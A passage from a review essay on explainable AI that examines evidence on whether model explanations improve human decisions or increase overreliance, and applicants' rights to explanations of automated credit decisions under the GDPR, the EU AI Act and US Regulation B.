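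### Accuracy with and without explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between set answers with different kinds of help. People who received a model's predictions with explanations were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people who had no help, but this gain includes the benefit of the predictions. They were only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who received predictions without explanations.

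In a loan experiment, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With that spread, an effect of 0.52 standard deviations would be almost six percentage points, and an effect of 0.09 would be about one.

Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which can come from unclear random assignment or from dropping participants after assigning them to a group. The gain over advice alone was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15) and no longer statistically significant.

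Haag also separated the results by type of explanation:

| Type of explanation | Gain over advice alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual (including anchors) | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution had a significant effect, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the table is a poor basis for choosing between them. The table also does not show the effect of model-agnostic explanation on its own, because a feature attribution can come from a model-agnostic method such as LIME or from a network's gradients. Haag could not test whether the method made a difference.

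An average near zero can hide both help and harm. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) also put the gain over advice alone at 0.07 in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier analysis of nine articles, but the gain was not significant with so few studies. They estimated that the true effect in a new setting could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The most harmful result came from Alufaisan and colleagues, who used anchors, a model-agnostic method, to explain predictions from court and census records. Some of the other "explanations" in the analysis were only confidence figures, and experts had written others by hand.

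Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined a wider set of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers spend less effort on explanations.

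Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to find and read papers on generative AI, and to extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better models. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Because the gain is measured against people without AI, it could also come from people accepting more of a good model's advice without judging it any better, like the loan officer. On average, people with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, this time by 0.35.

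### Loan applications and brain scans

The loan experiment by He and colleagues is one of the most direct tests of the premise, because most of its explanations were model-agnostic. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications, saw a model's advice on each, and could then change their answer. The model was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others also had either a dashboard or a chat assistant, where they could view SHAP values, plots of each feature's average effect, counterfactuals, predictions for altered applications, and the path through a decision tree.

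| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

Another group used a scripted chat that drew attention to the features they had relied on in their first answer. Their results were similar to those of the group that used the plain scripted chat.

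The differences in accuracy were not significant. The explanations made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Every group with explanations had significantly lower self-reliance than the group without them. Only the scripted chat significantly improved people's willingness to switch to correct advice. Someone who ignored the explanations and accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average.

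He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand the model better than they do. Results from the group whose assistant used a language model are consistent with this. The assistant turned the same explanations into fluent text, but the features these participants named as most important matched the SHAP ranking less well than those named by the other groups that received explanations.

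The experiment has limits. More than three-quarters of the participants had no background in machine learning, and the researchers added the language-model group after registering their plan. Only three of the ten recommendations were wrong, so each person's self-reliance score depends on very few decisions. But the drop from 57% to 29% or less appeared in all four groups with explanations, so it is unlikely to be due to one interface.

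Experts may use explanations better than laypeople. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The last improvement was not significant, and some of it might have come from looking at the scans again, since the heat maps were always shown last. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which uses a network's gradients, so the experiment did not test model-agnostic explanation. Good evidence from medicine is also scarce. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

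Some positive results come from experiments that could not have detected overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people more likely to follow it will make them more accurate. The study acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice would have different consequences.

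### Explanations that language models write

Language models usually give reasons for their answers unprompted. These reasons are not model-agnostic explanations like those from LIME or SHAP, which come from a separate procedure that tests how the model behaves. They are part of the model's output and may not describe how it reached the answer. But researchers can use them to study how people respond to advice that comes with reasons.

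In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Each person saw responses that the researchers had prepared with real language models and attributed to a fictional one called Theta. Some were right and some wrong, and they came with or without an explanation and links to sources.

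| Response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is probably why the wrong answers seemed more convincing than the right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

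These figures also show why accuracy alone can flatter an explanation. If the model is right with probability p, adding an explanation changes the user's accuracy, in percentage points, by

$$11.0\,p-4.6\,(1-p)$$

This is positive when p is above about 0.29. On questions like these, explanations would make people more accurate with almost any model worth using, although they also make people more likely to accept the model's mistakes.

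Explanations that contradicted themselves sometimes helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did this. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil by giving populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. Readers could find the mistake about Brazil with simple arithmetic, but people can rarely check a list of LIME weights so easily.

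### What an explanation can add for an ideal reasoner

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, approach the question through decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. They treat an explanation as a piece of information and ask how much it could improve a decision. The answer depends on the decision-maker, so they begin with an ideal one who knows how every piece of information relates to the truth and always chooses the action with the best expected result. If this person sees information V before choosing, the expected score is

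$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here s is the true state, such as whether a borrower will repay, a is the action, and u(a, s) is the score for taking that action in that state. The inner part is the best expected score given one piece of information v, and the outer part averages that score over everything the person might see.

Now suppose the person already has the features X and the model's prediction Ŷ. The explanation Z is the output of a procedure that takes only those two things as its input. Once X and Ŷ are known, Z is therefore fixed, and it cannot change the probability of any state:

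$$p(s\mid x,\hat y,z)=p(s\mid x,\hat y)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}$$

Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one piece of information from another without knowing the true state, the first cannot be worth more than the second in any decision. An ideal reasoner can work out the explanation from the features and the prediction, and can ignore the explanation if given it, so the features and the prediction are worth exactly as much with the explanation as without it.

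In the loan example, every high earner with a clean record has the same SHAP values, 0.30 for income and 0.15 for the record. If 92% of these applicants repay, an ideal loan officer who knows this will put the chance of repayment at 92% both before and after seeing the values. The randomness in LIME's sampling would not help either, because it is unrelated to whether the applicant will repay.

The proof does not show that explanations are useless. The ideal reasoner already knows how often applicants with each combination of features repay, so, as Guo and colleagues point out, they gain nothing from the model's prediction either. The proof also assumes that the person can see every feature used in the explanation. A doctor who has not seen a particular blood test could learn from an explanation that mentions it.

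The proof does show that when people have the same information as the model, an explanation can add value only by helping them use information they cannot fully exploit on their own. Guo and colleagues describe one kind of limited reasoner who reads the features imperfectly, as if through noise, and another who forms the right beliefs but sometimes chooses the wrong action. An explanation can help the first by making a relevant pattern easier to see. For example, a busy loan officer with eleven entries to consider may overlook the one that matters unless an explanation lists it first.

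This suggests that, before testing any explanation, researchers can estimate how well an ideal reasoner would do with the features and compare that with how much information people's unaided decisions already contain. If the gap is small, no explanation can help much.

Guo and colleagues applied this reasoning to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, which Ribeiro co-authored, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations offered almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions contained, and their average effects ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1.

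The hotel experiment also had a condition in which random words were highlighted. This raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for LIME, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 3 to 10 points for random words and 7 to 13 for LIME. Random highlights contain no information about why the model made its predictions, so most of LIME's benefit may have had another cause, such as people reading the reviews more carefully.

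### Making advice cheaper to check

Defenders of explanation can reply that many experiments give people little reason to use the explanations. Checking advice takes effort, and someone doing a dull task for a small payment may sensibly accept the model's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tests this idea by treating reliance as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefits.

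Explanations reduced overreliance compared with predictions alone when checking the answer without help took a lot of effort. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. A bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance. People were also willing to give up some of their payment for AI help on harder tasks or for explanations that were easier to understand. The study concludes that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, not simply a fixed feature of human thinking.

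A review by Raees and Papangelis also suggests that effort matters. It lists explanations based on features or similar examples among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. The measures that improved reliance include offering a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which means designing the task so that people have to think about the advice. Of the 22 papers reviewed, 20 tested novices, who may have had less at stake than a doctor or judge would.

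But effort helps only if people use it to check whether the model is right. In the loan experiment, participants with the dashboard took 34 minutes on average, compared with 22 for those who saw only the advice, but accepted more of the model's mistakes. They spent the extra time learning the model's reasons rather than judging whether the applicant would repay. A highlighted patch on an X-ray can be more useful, because a radiologist can examine that part of the lung independently.

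Fok and Weld have argued that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the advice in this way. Guo and colleagues disagree. They argue that a summary of a model's accuracy verifies no individual recommendation, but if it shows that the model is unreliable, people may make better use of their own knowledge. People might also learn that a certain kind of explanation tends to accompany mistakes, though they would need feedback on which predictions were wrong, and many users never get it. Both arguments leave room for model-agnostic explanations.

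People can also skip checks that are easy to make. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, participants who clicked got 37.0% of the answers right and those who did not got 24.2%. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

Knowing the subject may matter more than any of this. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people working with the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a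 task are better at deciding when to overrule the AI. Their 2024 analysis found the same pattern across studies. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

This is a problem for the fifth premise, because people have most reason to use a model when it is better than they are, which is also when they are least able to judge its reasons. The premise is most plausible for an expert who knows things the model does not, has a reason to look for mistakes, and can check what the explanation points to. For other users, current evidence gives little reason to expect more than a small gain in accuracy, and the loan experiment suggests they may become worse at rejecting bad advice. An organisation that wants to know how its own staff will respond to explanations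 needs to run a trial that includes wrong advice and compares staff who see explanations with colleagues who see the same predictions without them.

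## Explanations owed to people whom a model judges

A bank might run such a trial and find that explanations do not improve its staff's decisions. An applicant whom the bank refuses could still reasonably ask why. Many people believe that institutions owe reasons to anyone they turn down for a loan or a job, whether or not giving reasons improves any decision. This second argument for explanation does not depend on the fifth premise, but it still depends on the fourth, because a bank that gives a false reason has not given the applicant what it owes.

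### The case for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Vredenburgh starts from the premise that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy" when they deal with institutions that have power over them and that they cannot realistically avoid. This is the ability to put their interests and values to the people in charge and to further them within the institution.

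People need to know the rules to advocate for themselves. Someone who knows how lenders judge applications can plan ahead, for example by paying off a credit card before asking for a mortgage. After a refusal, an applicant who knows how the lender decided can look for a mistake or object that the rule is unfair. Vredenburgh concludes that this interest in self-advocacy is important enough to give people a right to explanation. The argument applies equally to a bureaucracy that has secret rules but no computers. It also applies when the refusal is correct, since the applicant still has to plan what to do next.

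In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor objects that people want these explanations for purposes that automated systems may be unable to serve. Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. For example, a regulator could test a lender's model on thousands of past applications and require low error rates for every group of customers. This would protect people who lack the time or skill to argue with a bank. Krishnan's point that people want interpretability mainly as a means to fairness or reliability supports this approach.

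But tests of outcomes measure averages. If a bank's records wrongly attribute another person's loan default to an applicant with the same name, the model's error rate hardly changes. The applicant is the person most likely to spot the mistake, but can do so only after learning that the default counted. The objection is therefore convincing about bad models, which a regulator can detect better than an individual can, but much less convincing about mistakes in one person's case. A refused applicant also cannot learn what to do next from good average outcomes.

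### Recourse and contestation

A rejected applicant needs different information for recourse, which means changing their own situation to get a better decision, than for contestation, which means showing that the decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out that researchers have developed many methods for recourse and few for contestation. They blame a lack of clear definitions, and add that lenders and employers have little incentive to provide evidence against their own decisions.

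Someone seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was right. Good recourse changes the applicant's circumstances so that the bank approves the loan and the applicant repays it. The advice therefore has to involve something the applicant can change. A counterfactual that makes the applicant ten years older or of a different race is useless as advice, but it could be valuable evidence in a discrimination complaint.

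Someone contesting a refusal believes that they would have repaid. To say exactly what would make the refusal wrong, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about the same person:

$$d^*=y,\qquad d=\mathbf{1}[\,p(x)>\tau\,],\qquad \hat d=\mathbf{1}[\,\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\,]$$

Each of the three decisions is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The first, d*, depends on y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay, so only a bank that knew the future could always get it right. The second is 1 if p(x), the true probability of repayment given the applicant's true details x, is above the bank's threshold τ. The third is the bank's actual decision, based on the model's estimate of that probability and the details in the bank's records, both of which can be wrong.

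An applicant has grounds to contest the refusal if it differs from either of the first two decisions. Those two decisions reflect the bank's own standards, because it wants to lend to people who will repay and has chosen how much risk to accept. The applicant only has to persuade the bank that it has failed to follow its aims, not that it should change them.

### One refused applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues tested three model-agnostic explanations against this standard, using a well-known dataset of 1,000 German loans. They trained a decision tree of unlimited size on 800 of the loans. The tree rejected one applicant's request for 1,344 marks. The counterfactual explanation was that it would have approved a request for 1,382 marks. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, 0.06, indicating that a larger request helped.

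Most people would find this absurd, because a difference of 38 marks should not matter and asking for more money should not make approval more likely. The counterfactual works as recourse, since the applicant can get the loan by asking for 38 marks more, although doing so does not make repayment more likely. But the counterfactual is weak evidence that the refusal was wrong. If the two requests deserve the same answer, the tree is wrong about one of them, but the right answer could be to refuse both.

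Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with an imaginary model that uses a single feature x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the threshold is 0.5, so the bank should approve everyone above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so it rises and then falls. Four applicants show what happens:

| x and true probability | Model's estimate | Decision | Correct? |
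|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Yes |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | No |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | No |

The applicant at 0.20 can fairly complain of inconsistency, because the bank approved a very similar applicant at 0.26. But the bank's mistake was approving the applicant at 0.26.

LIME does even less. At both 0.60 and 0.80, the best local surrogate is a line with a slope of −2, which matches the model exactly. Anyone who expects the probability of repayment to rise with x can see that something is wrong. But the slope is the same for an applicant whom the model judged correctly and for one whom it judged wrongly, so it cannot show which of them has grounds to contest the decision. Around 0.60, the model's estimates are wrong but every decision is right. Even to conclude that the estimates are wrong, one needs a surrogate that fits the model closely,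 since otherwise the odd slope might come from LIME.

For anchors, Freiesleben and colleagues used a smaller tree and a different refused applicant. The anchor was a rule that refused anyone in the lower current-account categories who wanted a loan for more than 31 months. It covered 83 training cases, all of which the tree refused. If someone believes that applicants in the upper savings categories should get loans of that length, the tree conflicts with that belief, because ten of those 83 cases were in the upper savings categories.

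Freiesleben and colleagues classify this conflict, too, as evidence only of an error somewhere nearby. That is right for an applicant without the savings. If an applicant has the savings and the belief is correct, then the refusal was wrong, but this follows from the belief and the refusal without the anchor.

The 1,344-mark example is extreme, because Freiesleben and colleagues searched all the refused applicants for the one with the closest counterfactual and deliberately let the tree overfit. The tree was right in about 68% of the 200 test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. It also refused 26.4% of the good borrowers. These figures imply that it refused about 70 people in the test, about 37 of whom were good borrowers. Since more than half of its refusals were mistakes, anyone it refused would have a better argument from the test results than from any of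 the three explanations. The test results are a reason to review all the refusals, though they do not show which applicants were wrongly refused.

### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case.

The first is disagreement between equally good models, such as those that differ only in the random seed used in training. Suppose a bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 60 would refuse an applicant while 40 would approve. If approval is correct, 60% of the models are wrong about this applicant. If refusal is correct, 40% are wrong. In either case the procedure has at least a 40% chance of producing a model that gets this applicant wrong:

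$$\Pr(\hat d\ne d)\;\ge\;\min\bigl\{\Pr(\hat d=1),\,\Pr(\hat d=0)\bigr\}$$

The applicant can fairly say that the result depended on chance, and that the bank should look at the case again unless it has a reason to prefer its own model. This does not mean that the refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the mistaken models are the 40 that disagree with the bank's. Even if all 100 models agreed, the bank could still be wrong, since they could all have learned the same error from the same data.

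An applicant has a stronger case against a decision when it was based on wrong data. In the earlier loan example, a high earner with missed payments scores 0.5 and the lender refuses the loan. If the missed payments belong to someone else, the correct score is 0.9 and the lender should have approved it. To show this, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used, prove what the correct data are, and have the model rerun on them. The lender could then defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. Such mistakes are more likely when a model needs a lot of information about each person, as COMPAS does.

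A counterfactual explanation provides most of what the applicant needs in this case. If the lender says that it would have approved the loan without the missed payments, and the applicant proves that there were none, the lender has no remaining grounds for the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues present this evidence as going beyond ordinary explanation methods, but it comes from the same kind of experiment, in which someone changes the input and runs the model again. Their negative result about counterfactuals concerns a weaker argument, in which the applicant has only an intuition that similar people deserve the same treatment.

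The third kind is evidence that the model never received. A student whom a program flags for cheating can produce early drafts and handwritten notes. A rejected loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. Even if the rejection was reasonable given the model's inputs, it may no longer be once the bank knows about the contract.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if predictions are ideal. This holds in general only if the decision threshold is one half. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and every applicant in some group has an 85% chance. The bank approves them all and is wrong about 15%. New evidence then shows that half of them have a 95% chance and the other half 75%. The bank now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 40%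 of the whole group. Its expected costs still fall, because an 80% threshold makes sense only if a default costs four times as much as a lost customer. The principle that decision-makers should use all available evidence still holds, but a careful lender that follows it may refuse more good borrowers.

The model usually cannot process the new evidence, so the applicant has to persuade a person. That favours people who are good at arguing, or who can pay someone else to do it.

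Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections to a decision, and their conclusion about explanations is too pessimistic once these are included. If changing only the applicant's race turns a refusal into an approval, the complaint is that race was used at all, so it does not matter whether the prediction was accurate.

### When the explainer and the applicant are opponents

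Contrary to the assumption so far, the bank often does not share the applicant's wish to get the decision right, because reversing a refusal costs money and may invite more complaints. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the two sides' interests conflict in most situations where the law demands explanations. A developer who uses SHAP to debug a model wants an accurate explanation, whereas a company explaining a refusal to someone who may sue wants the refusal to look justified. The company also chooses the method, the settings and which results to show.

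The company can choose an explanation that suits it without lying, because post-hoc explanations are ambiguous. Suppose the high earner with missed payments has a score of 0.5. If the lender compares this applicant with the whole population, SHAP gives income +0.20 and the payment record −0.15. If it compares the applicant only with people it approved, income gets 0 and the record gets −0.40. Both results are correct, so the lender can publish the second to make the missed payments look decisive, or the first to seem generous about income. Counterfactuals give a company similar freedom. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have led to approval, the lender can mention only the income.

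Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanation methods cannot give people the transparency that such laws are meant to provide. Leonelli adds that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. The company can admit that the explanation was poor and still defend the decision.

This argument is weaker when people can query the model themselves. An applicant who can enter a different postcode does not have to rely on the lender's choice of counterfactual, and a regulator can compute SHAP values against any group it chooses. The argument is therefore an objection to relying on the lender for the explanation, not to explaining a model through its inputs and outputs. But most refused applicants cannot query the model, so they have only the explanation the lender sends them.

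### What European data protection law requires

An Austrian case shows how bad such an explanation can be. A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also supplied a score that showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had evidently reached the opposite result.

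CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to access their personal data. If a purely automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where Article 22 allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people have the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the EU's highest court interpreted "decision" broadly in an earlier credit-scoring case, so a credit agency cannot easily avoid these duties by saying that another company made the decision.

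In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The main purpose of this right is to let them respond to the decision and contest it. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, even if the process is complex.

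Neither publishing an algorithm nor describing every step is enough, because ordinary people could not follow either one. The court suggested something much closer to a counterfactual: in a case like CK's, the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release, gives this suggestion the same prominence as the statement that an algorithm alone is not enough.

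This is the best legal support for model-agnostic explanation, since anyone who can run a model can work out how changed data would alter its output. Wachter and colleagues argued for counterfactuals under the same regulation in 2017. But the court approved no particular method and left the final assessment to the national judges. A list of LIME weights would be harder to defend because it describes a surrogate, while the law requires the principles the company applied, and because many applicants would not understand it.

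In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue that legal compliance calls for explanations drawn from the process that made the decision, which would rule out any computed from outside the model. Their reason is that an outside procedure can match a model's outputs without reflecting how it produced them. The court's suggestion is less strict. If an income of €2,000 a month would have changed the result, an applicant who is told so learns something about the actual process, even if whoever worked this out never looked inside the model.

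The Court of Justice was more cautious about letting people verify what a company tells them. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended that CK receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The list would have let CK check whether the explanation was true, but it would also have revealed other people's data, and the firm said its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that in such cases the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a general rule denying people access to protect trade secrets.

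This is a sensible answer to Bordt and colleagues' problem, because a judge can check an explanation that the applicant cannot. It is also slow. CK's case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month, and it was still going on more than five years after the Austrian federal court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019.

Freiesleben and colleagues believe that the GDPR already gives people some right to all three of their stronger kinds of evidence, but the support is uneven. People can see their personal data and demand corrections, which covers wrong data, and their right to state their point of view lets them submit new evidence. For disagreement between models, Freiesleben and colleagues rely on a broad reading of "explanation" and on a recital that tells companies to minimise errors. The court has not gone that far. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that companies would have to train extra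 models and that letting applicants query a model could expose trade secrets, but they reply that if a company can't support contestation, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

The GDPR's right to an explanation of a decision's logic covers only purely automated decisions, so a bank may be able to avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for that situation. It covers decisions that a company or public body bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, when the decision seriously affects someone. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

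Article 13 instead helps the organisations that use high-risk systems. It requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations to interpret the output and use it properly, and to provide instructions that cover the systems' capabilities and limits. A bank could receive excellent instructions from its supplier without telling its applicants anything.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed when Article 13 of the EU's AI Act takes effect. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, no lender has to comply with it yet.

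It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The amending regulation does not list it among the postponed provisions, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not move. Formally, the right to an explanation has applied since then. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these do not apply until December 2027. The European Union also kept an exemption for high-risk systems already in service when those rules take effect. The Act will apply to them only if someone significantly changes their design after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. Read literally, the exemption would prevent anyone from using Article 86 against a credit or hiring system that is in service now. A court may have to decide whether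 lawmakers intended this.

### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Neither article names a method of explanation. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which methods would suit the Act best. They translated each provision into properties that an explanation should have. For Article 86, the explanation should name every feature that influenced the decision and no others, stay the same for similar cases, resist manipulation to some extent, and be short. They then scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property.

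The final score is the average of three parts: faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. Within each part, a mandatory property has a weight of 1 and a partly required one has a weight of 0.5. For Article 86, the robustness part is therefore

$$R=\frac{\text{stability}+0.5\times\text{resistance to manipulation}}{1.5}$$

with both marks first divided by 5. Applying the formula to their marks gives these results for four of the methods, including DiCE, a program that finds several different counterfactuals:

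| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the technical documentation that developers must prepare and for Article 13, which Sovrano and colleagues scored together with the Act's rules on human oversight.

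These numbers look more objective than they are. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a first set of marks, then reviewed the literature and changed every one. They say that the marks are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods, and that a high score does not prove compliance. A score of 0.80 does not mean that a method meets 80% of the legal requirements, because the lowest mark is 1 out of 5 and a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20.

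Sovrano and colleagues checked that the methods' ranking stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not report a similar check on the marks, which matter more. SHAP received full marks for naming only relevant features and for missing none. Those marks are hard to reconcile with the four-row model of Létoffé and colleagues, in which SHAP gives zero to the only relevant feature and all the credit to an irrelevant one. If both marks fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's overall score would drop to 0.67 and anchors would come first.

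The ranking also leaves out what the applicant wants to do with the explanation. The Court of Justice ties the GDPR's right of explanation to contesting the decision, and the type of explanation it suggested most resembles a counterfactual. DiCE, which produces counterfactuals, scores well below SHAP. A lender would do better to choose a method for its refusal letters by what applicants could do with the explanations than by the method's score.

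### American credit notices and the NIST framework

American law required lenders to give reasons long before the current debate. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually used. The duty applies whether or not a human made the decision, but it covers only credit, so someone turned down for a job has no right to reasons under this law.

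The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways of choosing the reasons but requires neither. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are exactly what SHAP computes when it uses the same group as background data. SHAP therefore extends a legally accepted practice to models that do not add up points.

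In the loan example, a low earner with missed payments scores 0.2. Compared with all applicants, SHAP assigns −0.20 to income and −0.05 to the payment record, so the lender might list both as reasons for the refusal. The applicant might then keep up with payments for a year, apply again and still score 0.2, because a clean record adds nothing to a low earner's score. The notice would be bad advice even though it summarized the model fairly. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons, not advice, so the notice could be lawful and still fail an applicant who wants recourse.

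The principal reasons can also depend on chance, as Hwang and colleagues found when they ran SHAP repeatedly on the same credit predictions. A lender can reduce this problem by using a fixed, carefully chosen background group and by listing several reasons when their values are close. It could avoid the problem by using an additive scorecard, whose points show directly where the applicant fell short.

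Unlike these laws, NIST's risk framework is voluntary and gives applicants no rights. It distinguishes explainability (how a system works) from interpretability (what its output means given the system's purpose). It also recommends adapting explanations to the recipient's role and knowledge, so a lender following it would give its engineers and its refused applicants different explanations. Neither the framework nor the GDPR, the AI Act or Regulation B requires these explanations to come from a model-agnostic method. A lender with a short, readable model could explain a refusal by showing the applicant the rule and data it used, and the applicant could check both.

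## Large language models and access to their internals

A lender that assesses applicants with a three-rule model can print the rules in its refusal letters, but it cannot do this with a large language model, because nobody can state the rules such a model follows. Large language models respond to a prompt, the text they receive, by writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many also work as agents, opening files, running programs or sending messages over many steps to finish a task.

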